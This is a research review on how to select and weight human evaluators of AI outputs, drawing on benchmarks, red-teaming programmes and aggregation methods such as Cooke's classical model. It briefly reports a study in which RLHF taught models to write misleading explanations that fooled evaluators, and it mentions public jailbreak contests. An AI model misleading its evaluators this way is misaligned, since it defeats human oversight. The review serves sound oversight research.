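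Experience in medicine, law or invented languages had no significant effect in the second experiment. This is weaker evidence against a benefit from expertise than it seems, because the analysis estimated a single effect of medical experience across all 48 questions. A doctor could have done much better on the surgery questions without affecting the result noticeably, since most of the questions were about other subjects. Participants also reported their own experience, which was recorded only as yes or no.

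Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 and 6 in the groups that had seen the answers. Luck alone would produce about 6 points on 48 questions, so the scores of people who had seen the model's answers showed hardly any difference in ability. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that seeing the model's conclusion first may waste an excellent evaluator's ability.

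Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a model beat both the model and unaided people on difficult questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They attribute this to people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it helps less as models learn more. If so, the most useful evaluator is someone who knows what the model still doesn't, who might be a specialist of any age.

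People who notice a flaw may also fail to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings (d′ of about 1.1). But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error than after a correct AI rating (21% against 17%).

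### Whether a model's help can replace knowledge

GPQA, a set of science questions published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, gives an idea of how large the gap in domain knowledge can be. People with or studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even with more than half an hour per question and full use of the web. These non-experts were also highly educated, so the gap is in subject knowledge, not rank. Leading models have since overtaken the experts, but a non-expert who closed the gap by copying a model's answer would be trusting the model they are supposed to check.

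Debate has helped human judges who lacked information rather than training. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. If someone who could read the story would always be right, debate closed 70% of the gap. Debate may help less when judges lack training. A quotation from the story can settle a question about its plot, but someone without medical training may not understand a quotation from a surgery textbook.

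Kenton and colleagues (2024) covered harder subjects, but used weaker AI models as judges, so their results don't show how well junior or senior people would perform. According to the summary by Recchia and colleagues, debate had no consistent advantage over a single model arguing for its own answer. Judges did better with debate when the single model was wrong and worse when it was right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten the single-model approach.

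Written critiques help people notice problems they can then confirm for themselves. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code and found that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with the model reported fewer non-existent bugs than the model did alone. Neither result shows whether critiques help juniors more than seniors. Graders of AI-written proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) said that model-written summaries of possible issues made them faster and more accurate, but this was their own impression.

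*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers the best recent sign that explanations can help people catch errors. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| What people saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
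| With an explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers therefore scored lower than they would have by copying them, while people who read its explanations scored 12.5 points higher than the AI.

The opposite happened with photographs of moles, where written explanations made lay people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. A plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas a lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can't easily tell whether that is true or whether it matters. If this is right, a model's help can substitute for effort and careful reading, but much less so for domain knowledge.

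Training can also teach models to write misleading explanations. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, on questions about long texts and on programming tasks. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes per answer. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The experiment didn't compare evaluators by seniority, but it is another reason not to rely on experience of how earlier models sounded when they were wrong.

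### Familiarity with AI

People who use language models every day do become very good at one task, recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five frequent users, who got no training or feedback, to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI. Half were AI-written, and the group's majority vote misclassified one article.

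The researchers also tested four people who rarely or never used language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, this group identified 57% of the AI-written ones but also mislabeled 52% of the human-written ones as AI, giving a d′ of about 0.1. The frequent users identified 93% and mislabeled 4%, for a d′ of about 3.2. The group of four was still fairly confident, at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

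This effect of experience is large, but the experience is with AI, and a student may well have more of that than a head of department. The effect also depended on which model wrote the articles. One of the five people identified 87% to 100% of AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% when they came from a newer model, and none after an attempt to make that model's writing sound more human. This did not show in the majority vote because the other four kept doing well.

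Spotting AI authorship and spotting a flaw are different tasks. The frequent users recognized AI text mostly by overused words such as "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. An evaluator of AI outputs already knows that a model wrote them, and the model's correct proofs have much the same style as its faulty ones. Someone could therefore identify AI text perfectly and do no better than chance at finding its flaws. Knowing a model's habits might still help an evaluator decide what to check, such as every reference, but Russell and colleagues did not test that.

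A large experiment on checking published research offers a little evidence about experience with AI. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper, find errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT without reading the paper or its code.

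| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, a statistically significant difference. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with an AI assistant may have felt less responsible for the result. The games took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence of what current models can do alone. The drop in major errors may outlast those models if it came from how people behave when they have help.

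Among the AI-assisted teams, those with more AI experience seemed to find their first errors sooner, but the evidence fell just short of statistical significance. The article's main results don't compare teams by academic rank, which would be difficult anyway because the organisers formed the teams at random and a professor could end up working with two students. If that team found a serious error, readers couldn't tell from its score who had spotted it.

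## How evaluation and red-team programmes choose people

Organisations that test AI models have to choose evaluators without good evidence on which kind of seniority helps. Many ask for experience or credentials first and then test how well people do the work. They report how they recruit and how often their evaluators agree, but rarely compare senior evaluators with junior ones.

### Experience first, then a test

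OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark that tests AI models on a fixed set of tasks from 44 occupations. People who work in each occupation compare the models' work with a human expert's. The task writers needed at least four years' experience in their occupation (they averaged 14) and a CV showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than one applicant in ten.

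Once people had joined, OpenAI promoted them for the quality of their work. Its researchers read all the early tasks, found the people who consistently wrote good ones, and trained them to review other people's tasks. The most skilled reviewers became lead reviewers and looked for more talent. This makes good use of the evidence from people's work on the project, although someone who writes good tasks may not be as good at finding flaws.

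The 14-year average applies to the people who wrote the tasks, not those who graded the models. The paper describes the graders only as "additional occupational experts", so it doesn't show how senior they were.

Some benchmarks select experts by both experience and testing. *Xpertbench* (2026) required at least three years of practice and dropped experts whose work was inconsistent. The 49 experts behind the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) averaged about ten years of experience, and the firms that recruited them checked their seniority and former employers and tested their skills. *AgenticVBench* (2026), which tests AI on video editing, rejected applicants who had too few years of relevant work or did not complete a calibration exercise. Nine of its 20 experts came from video AI companies and averaged only four years of experience. The benchmark needed people who knew how AI video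 tools fail, and those tools are too new for anyone to have decades of experience with them.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) describes its 256 experts by their former employers, such as McKinsey and Morgan Stanley, and by their mean experience of 12.9 years. As a check, experts did 96 tasks from scratch that they had not worked on before, and this exposed a minor problem in 10% of them. The tasks took 1.37 hours on average, but experts had estimated 1.70, an overestimate of 24%. (The paper gives 33% because it compares the actual time with the estimate for the whole benchmark.) Long experience didn't prevent these mistakes, and having a second person do the work revealed them.

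A minimum of three or four years' experience also keeps beginners out. A programme with such a minimum has no data on how well the people it turned away would have done, so its results provide little evidence about whether the minimum is worth having.

### How often experts agree

Without an answer key, programmes usually report how often two evaluators agree. GDPval's graders ranked unlabelled pieces of work and took over an hour for each comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a grader's verdict a score H of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

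agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

It came to 71%, where two people tossing coins would reach 50%. To see what this implies about accuracy, suppose there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better, and each grader independently picks it with probability p. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Graders would agree 71% of the time if they were each right about 82% of the time or only 18% of the time. Professionals seem unlikely to do that badly, but the agreement figure can't rule it out. A shared preference for neat formatting could also raise agreement.

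Physicians play a similar role in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote the grading criteria and checked the automatic grading. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of them. In each, a physician decided whether a model's response met one criterion.

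The physicians were split in 22.5% of cases, usually with two physicians to a case. Agreement of almost 78% seems high, but they answered "met" 77% of the time. Two physicians who did so without reading the response would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. (HealthBench's makers reported agreement of 55% to 75%, presumably calculated differently.)

Physicians differed little in how lenient they were. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, because a careless physician who ticks "met" at random can be as lenient as a careful one.

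Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging questions in their own specialty. They had to infer each anonymous physician's specialty from the questions that person had graded, and they acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

When a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for a conversation without uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were about the same as for a conversation without uncertainty. Giving evaluators a fuller description of the patient might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

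OpenAI's successor benchmark uses more physicians for each case. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review, and physicians from the matching specialty wrote the human answers for comparison. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses. If OpenAI planted errors in some of the responses physicians review and recorded each physician's years in practice, it could measure the effect of experience far more precisely than any experiment so far.

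Business experts agree even less on exact scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two people scoring the same answer came within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time.

### Safety researchers judging AI-written proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied judgements of whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, a question with no quick answer. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

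Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence, with 90 minutes for every 15 proposals. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements, and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
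|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% of 123 comparisons | 46% of 114 |
| Medium | 49% of 171 | 42% of 174 |
| Strong | 59% of 76 | 68% of 65 |
| All | 53% of 370 | 49% of 353 |

Initial agreement was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair slightly less often, 49% of the time. Agreement rose only in the 18% of comparisons made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could be due to chance.

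One researcher also made 30 of the 58 confident judgements in the breakdown by person, and agreed with the other pair in 62% of them. Six others made the remaining 28 and agreed in about 75%, while three people were never strongly confident after discussion. The difference in agreement may be due to chance. But selecting judgements by confidence gives the most influence to whoever feels sure most often, who may not be the best judge.

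For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Part of the increase was to be expected, because requiring a two-point gap removes pairs with close scores.

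The 77% is a rate of agreement, although the paper describes it as the accuracy of experienced researchers. The "right" answer for each pair is what one confident researcher preferred, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which were more useful. The ten researchers also came from two organisations, so they may share preferences that other researchers don't.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the share for each cause is approximate.

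| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

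Seniority would most obviously help with knowledge of earlier work, but differences in that knowledge caused only 9% of the disagreements. Misreading was almost twice as common, and a busy senior researcher may misread as often as anyone. Experience may improve predictions about what will work, but someone would have to run the experiments to find out. People who weigh novelty and importance differently may not be mistaken.

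The study is too small to compare researchers by experience. Before discussion, individual agreement rates ranged from 45% to 61%, but chance alone would produce a range at least that wide. Baig and colleagues recommend that future projects give researchers proposals from their own narrow areas, which would match proposals to domain knowledge rather than years of experience.

### Editors and doctoral students

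A study of management research compared people much further apart in seniority. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced 120 published papers to short pitches that gave only the research question and its theoretical framing. They asked journal editors, editorial board members, doctoral students and postdocs to sort the pitches into four tiers of quality. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that had published the paper. Each tier had 30 papers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

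| | Editors and board members | Doctoral students and postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 174 |
| Average ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote, without ties | 41.6% of 89 pitches | 40.8% of 103 pitches |

Individually, the editors were 4.5 points more accurate than the juniors. If every rating is treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from just below zero to nearly 10 points, so seniority may help slightly, as in the Australian and New Zealand workshops. The juniors' majority vote drew on far more ratings per pitch, but when Gong and colleagues repeatedly sampled junior panels as small as the editors' panels, they found no clear difference between the groups. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict accuracy either.

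The comparison may slightly favour the juniors, because Gong and colleagues excluded juniors who spent less than a minute on each pitch but kept all the editors, including any who rushed.

Journal tier is also a weak standard for scoring these judgements, as Gong and colleagues recognise. Editors accept papers partly for their data and methods, which the pitches left out, and a good paper can end up in a modest journal. This lowers everyone's score, but it shouldn't disadvantage editors, because the standard is based on decisions by people like them. The pitches contained more information than people used. A small language model trained on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, sorted 59.2% correctly.

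### Who finds failures in red teaming

Red-team programmes often choose people to match a particular risk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes starting with the questions OpenAI has about a model. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural sciences and cybersecurity, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. The paper suggests varying the team's professional background, education level, age, gender, location and languages according to the model. It lists age and education as sources of variety, not as minimum requirements.

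Programmes would find it hard to require many years of red-teaming experience because the occupation is so new. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China. More than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and nobody had more than four years.

Other organisers set very different requirements. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published examples of red teaming, 38 of which used human testers. Some stated no requirement for participants, some used crowdworkers, and others recruited licensed professionals or security specialists. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Because the exercises differ so much, finding more failures in one than in another doesn't show that its testers were better.

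One public programme chose people by their results. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise held with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make AI systems fail at everyday jobs, for instance by getting a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew the team for a second exercise, on office software, from the 30 highest scorers. The first exercise thus served as a pretest, much like the trial review that the conference used to select student reviewers. Kennedy and colleagues report that the team had a wide mix of backgrounds and disciplines, but there was no team chosen by credentials to compare it with.

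A large crowd can produce many successful attacks. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, counted 1.8 million attempts in a month-long public challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute. About 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. But the contest covered only 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours. If every behaviour was a target on every model, each combination had 64 successes on average. Many of them therefore probably exposed the same weakness.

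Players' results in this kind of contest tend to be very unequal. Nearly everyone solves the simple challenges, but only a few highly skilled players get past the more complex defences. Organisers who want those players have to look at results, because they can't learn much about a crowd's few best members from its average experience.

A red team also needs only one member to find a given failure. If n people search independently and each finds it with probability p, then

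chance that someone finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist has a 30% chance of finding a certain failure and each of 20 members of the public has a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of the 20 finds it is 46%. If the failure is a subtle mistake in a chemistry answer, each member of the public may have only a 0.1% chance, and the group's chance drops to 2%. Real crowds are less effective than this calculation suggests because participants copy one another's ideas. A crowd is therefore a good choice for failures that anyone could recognise, but specialists are better for failures that take domain knowledge.

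People also need the right background to recognise some kinds of harm. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together experts in culture, language and AI from nine Asian countries for its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. They tested four language models for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their own countries and produced over 1,000 successful prompts. The organisers then opened an online round to the public. A foreign professor of linguistics might miss an insult that a local teenager would notice, so local knowledge is probably more useful than seniority for this kind of testing.

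The Singapore figures don't measure how much background changes people's judgements, because outsiders didn't rate the same outputs. Professional background may matter too. Borgohain and Mariathas note that HealthBench's makers attributed some of the physicians' disagreement to differences in specialisation, risk tolerance and sense of how serious a problem was.

People's backgrounds should matter less when success is a matter of fact. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* of 2026 had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries test whether AI applications leak data. People from different countries can all check whether a secret has appeared on the screen, even if they disagree about whether a joke is offensive.

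### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires human overseers to have competence, training and authority. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as grading students or screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

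These requirements are all distinct from seniority. An employer can test competence directly instead of counting years. Training has to cover the AI system, which a department head may never have used. It doesn't guarantee good oversight, as the trial in Pakistan of physicians with AI training showed. Authority often comes with rank, but an employer can give it to a junior person. For example, a hospital could let a newly qualified radiographer hold back any AI report that looks wrong until a second person has read the scan.

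## How to select and weight evaluators

When several reviewers check the same AI output and disagree, their employer needs a rule for combining their verdicts. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, the best rule depends only on how often each one is right, so a senior reviewer's vote should count for more only if that reviewer is more accurate.

### The best rule for independent judges

Suppose flawed and sound outputs are equally common, and an evaluator judges both kinds correctly 80% of the time. This person calls a flawed output flawed with a probability of 0.8, and a sound one with a probability of 0.2. Hearing the verdict "flawed" therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The same verdict from someone who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each vote a weight:

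weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that the person is right. The panel adds up the weights on each side and accepts the verdict with the larger total. Someone who only guesses gets a weight of 0. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other rule is right more often, provided that mistakes are independent and the panel knows everyone's accuracy.

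Suppose a hypothetical panel has one senior who is right 80% of the time (weight 1.39) and three juniors who are each right 70% of the time (weight 0.85 each). If all three juniors disagree with the senior, they outweigh the senior by 2.54 to 1.39. But if just one junior agrees with the senior, those two outweigh the other two juniors by 2.23 to 1.69.

| Who decides | Share of verdicts that are right |
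|---|---|
| Majority of the three juniors | 78.4% |
| Senior alone | 80.0% |
| All four, one vote each, coin toss for ties | 81.6% |
| All four, log-odds weights | 84.7% |
| All four, one vote each, senior breaks ties | 84.7% |

The last two rows match because their methods always produce the same verdict. When each person has one vote, a tie means that the senior has exactly one junior on their side, and both methods then give the senior's verdict. The panel reaches the same verdicts whenever the senior's vote counts for more than one junior's vote and less than three. If it counts for more than three, the senior decides every case and accuracy falls back to 80%.

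The senior's tie-breaking vote helps only if the senior really is more accurate. If the juniors are right 70% of the time and the senior with probability p, then

panel accuracy = 0.343 + 0.63p

A senior who is right only 60% of the time lowers the panel's accuracy to 72.1%, worse than letting the juniors decide alone. A programme that assigns tie-breaking votes by job title could easily make this mistake.

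The panel's rule, like a single evaluator's flagging threshold, has to account for real flaws usually being rarer than sound outputs. If 5% of outputs are flawed and a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, the panel's score should start at ln(19), or 2.94, in favor of "sound". Only a unanimous flag, worth 3.93, can outweigh this, so the panel would catch just 27% of the flaws. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the panel catches 84.7%.

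Many people are better at one kind of output than the other, and then their flags and passes deserve different weights:

weight of a flag = ln(sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

weight of a pass = ln(specificity ÷ (1 − sensitivity))

The hypothetical senior, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, gets a weight of 2.08 for a flag and 1.50 for a pass. The junior, with 0.85 and 0.80, gets 1.45 for a flag and 1.67 for a pass. The junior's passes count for more than the senior's because the junior flags more readily and so passes fewer flawed outputs.

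A fingerprint experiment shows how far these weights can differ. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) gave 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 untrained people of similar age, gender and education 24 difficult pairs of prints each, knowing which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners recognised 77% of the matching pairs and novices 70%, so a test with only matching pairs would have suggested that training hardly matters. But examiners recognised 88% of the non-matching pairs, compared with 48% for novices. By the formulas above, an examiner's verdict of "same finger" deserves about six times the weight of a novice's, and a verdict of "different fingers" about three times.

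### When people make the same mistakes

The calculation for the four-person panel assumed independent mistakes. Colleagues who took the same course or read the same outdated guideline will often be wrong together. Suppose that on some outputs the three juniors all give the same answer for this reason, and that they judge the rest independently. The share of outputs with a common answer is then equal to the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, and

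panel accuracy = 0.847 − 0.147ρ

If the juniors' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the panel is right 81.8% of the time. Above 0.32, the panel does worse than the senior alone, because three juniors who make the same mistake still get three votes and outvote the senior.

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

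With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. A thousand judges are worth only about five.

Most recent measurements of shared mistakes come from AI models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, so the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another and on similar language tasks, and found that they were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On one set of questions, all nine models agreed on about a third of the items and were wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

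People seem to share fewer mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so any mistake most people made counted as correct. The estimate also comes from resampling the pooled labels rather than tracking individuals across items. Evaluators from the same department could be much more alike in the mistakes they make.

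Accurate judges can make correlated mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies that were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their mistakes correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Three eminent professors who trained in the same school of thought might also make correlated mistakes, although we can't infer that from tests of AI models.

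Choosing people only because they differ isn't reliable either. Those three models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models reached 91.5%. On a second dataset, where average individual accuracy was no higher than 71% in any group, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Variety seems most useful when no available evaluator is very accurate.

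### The cost of learning the weights

To use log-odds weights, a programme has to know how accurate each person is. The number of scored items per person needed to tell two accuracies apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, each person must judge (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 items. At 20 minutes an item, that is almost 100 hours of testing per person. If both people judge the same items and their mistakes correlate at 0.3, about 200 items are enough, because a hard item lowers both scores.

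A short test can easily rank people wrongly. On 30 items, someone who is right 70% of the time will tie with or beat someone who is right 80% of the time more than one time in five. Very poor evaluators are much easier to identify, since about 36 items per person are enough to tell 80% accuracy from coin tossing.

Log-odds weights exaggerate the luck in short tests. If the senior gets 9 of 10 test items right and each of the three juniors gets 6, the formula gives the senior a weight of 2.20 and each junior 0.41. The senior then outweighs all three juniors combined and decides every case. If the true accuracies are 80% and 70%, weighting by these test scores lowers the panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 80%. A perfect score is even worse because it produces an infinite weight.

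The remedy is to shrink everyone's score towards the average. Berend and Kontorovich derive the best weights for a programme that already has a reasonable idea of how accurate its evaluators tend to be:

weight = ln((a + number right) ÷ (b + number wrong))

Here a and b act as right and wrong answers credited to every evaluator before testing. A programme whose evaluators usually get about 75% right might set a to 15 and b to 5. The senior with 9 of 10 then gets a weight of ln(24 ÷ 6), or 1.39, and a junior with 6 of 10 gets ln(21 ÷ 9), or 0.85. These happen to be the correct weights for the invented panel. The starting values matter less as real results accumulate.

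Berend and Kontorovich also tried a cruder weight, the test score minus one half, in their simulations with five experts. With few test items, it did better than the unshrunk log-odds weight, which caught up after about 13 items in one simulation and about 60 in another. Shrunken weights did best throughout the second simulation, in which the starting values matched how the experts' accuracies varied.

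Equal weights therefore do well because moderate errors in the weights often change no decisions, as in the four-person panel, while a short test can produce large errors. Even accurate weights may add little. When Kohli weighted nine models by their accuracy, measured against the answer key, the panel improved on a simple majority vote by at most 0.2 percentage points. The models had fairly similar accuracies and shared many mistakes, so no set of weights could have helped much.

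### Cooke's classical model

Weighting has worked better when experts estimate quantities. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety, developed a method called the classical model. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every quantity, choosing the low and high values so that they see a 90% chance that the truth lies between them. Some of the quantities are test questions from the expert's field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

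The organisers score each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration, which Cooke now calls statistical accuracy, is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the expert's stated chances were right. For instance, if 7 of 10 true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the chance of that many misses is about one in 110,000. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is below a set minimum. The organisers then use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

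To test the weights fairly, researchers have to score them on questions they didn't use to set them. Colson and Cooke did this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

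The comparison scored each method by multiplying its calibration by its informativeness, the same score that determines the weights. Equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights won because they gave much narrower ranges. A user who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

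Cooke and colleagues also report that weighting experts by performance brought middle estimates 65% closer to the truth than averaging the experts' own middle values. The figure comes from an error ratio of 1.65, which means the typical error fell by 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights reduced it by 32%, so most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, and the weights added little. This comparison also appears to use the same questions to set and test the weights.

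Critics have questioned the evidence for performance weights since 2008. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because an expert who did well on the removed question gets less weight when the panel has to answer it. This objection is sound, and it is one reason they hold back a fifth of the questions at once. Bolger and Rowe published another critique, and *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that their critique made no use of the extensive public data on the experts' performance.

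The studies in Colson and Cooke's collection had only 7 to 17 test questions each, far fewer than 290. That was still enough to separate experts, because in a typical study the best expert's calibration score was hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst one's. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, the large differences disappeared, so luck can't explain them. Colson and Cooke also report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

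Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, so seniority would not have identified the good experts. Burgman and colleagues found much the same in their workshops. People who check AI outputs usually give yes-or-no verdicts, which carry less information than ranges, so a programme can't expect the same precision from ten questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, also call the method fairly demanding, and good test questions are hard to write.

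### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate people's accuracy from their disagreements alone. The method starts with a provisional answer for each output, such as the majority verdict, then compares each person's verdicts with those answers to estimate their sensitivity and specificity. It uses these estimates to weight the verdicts and produce better answers, and repeats the process until the answers and weights stop changing. Someone who often disagrees with otherwise reliable people gets a low weight.

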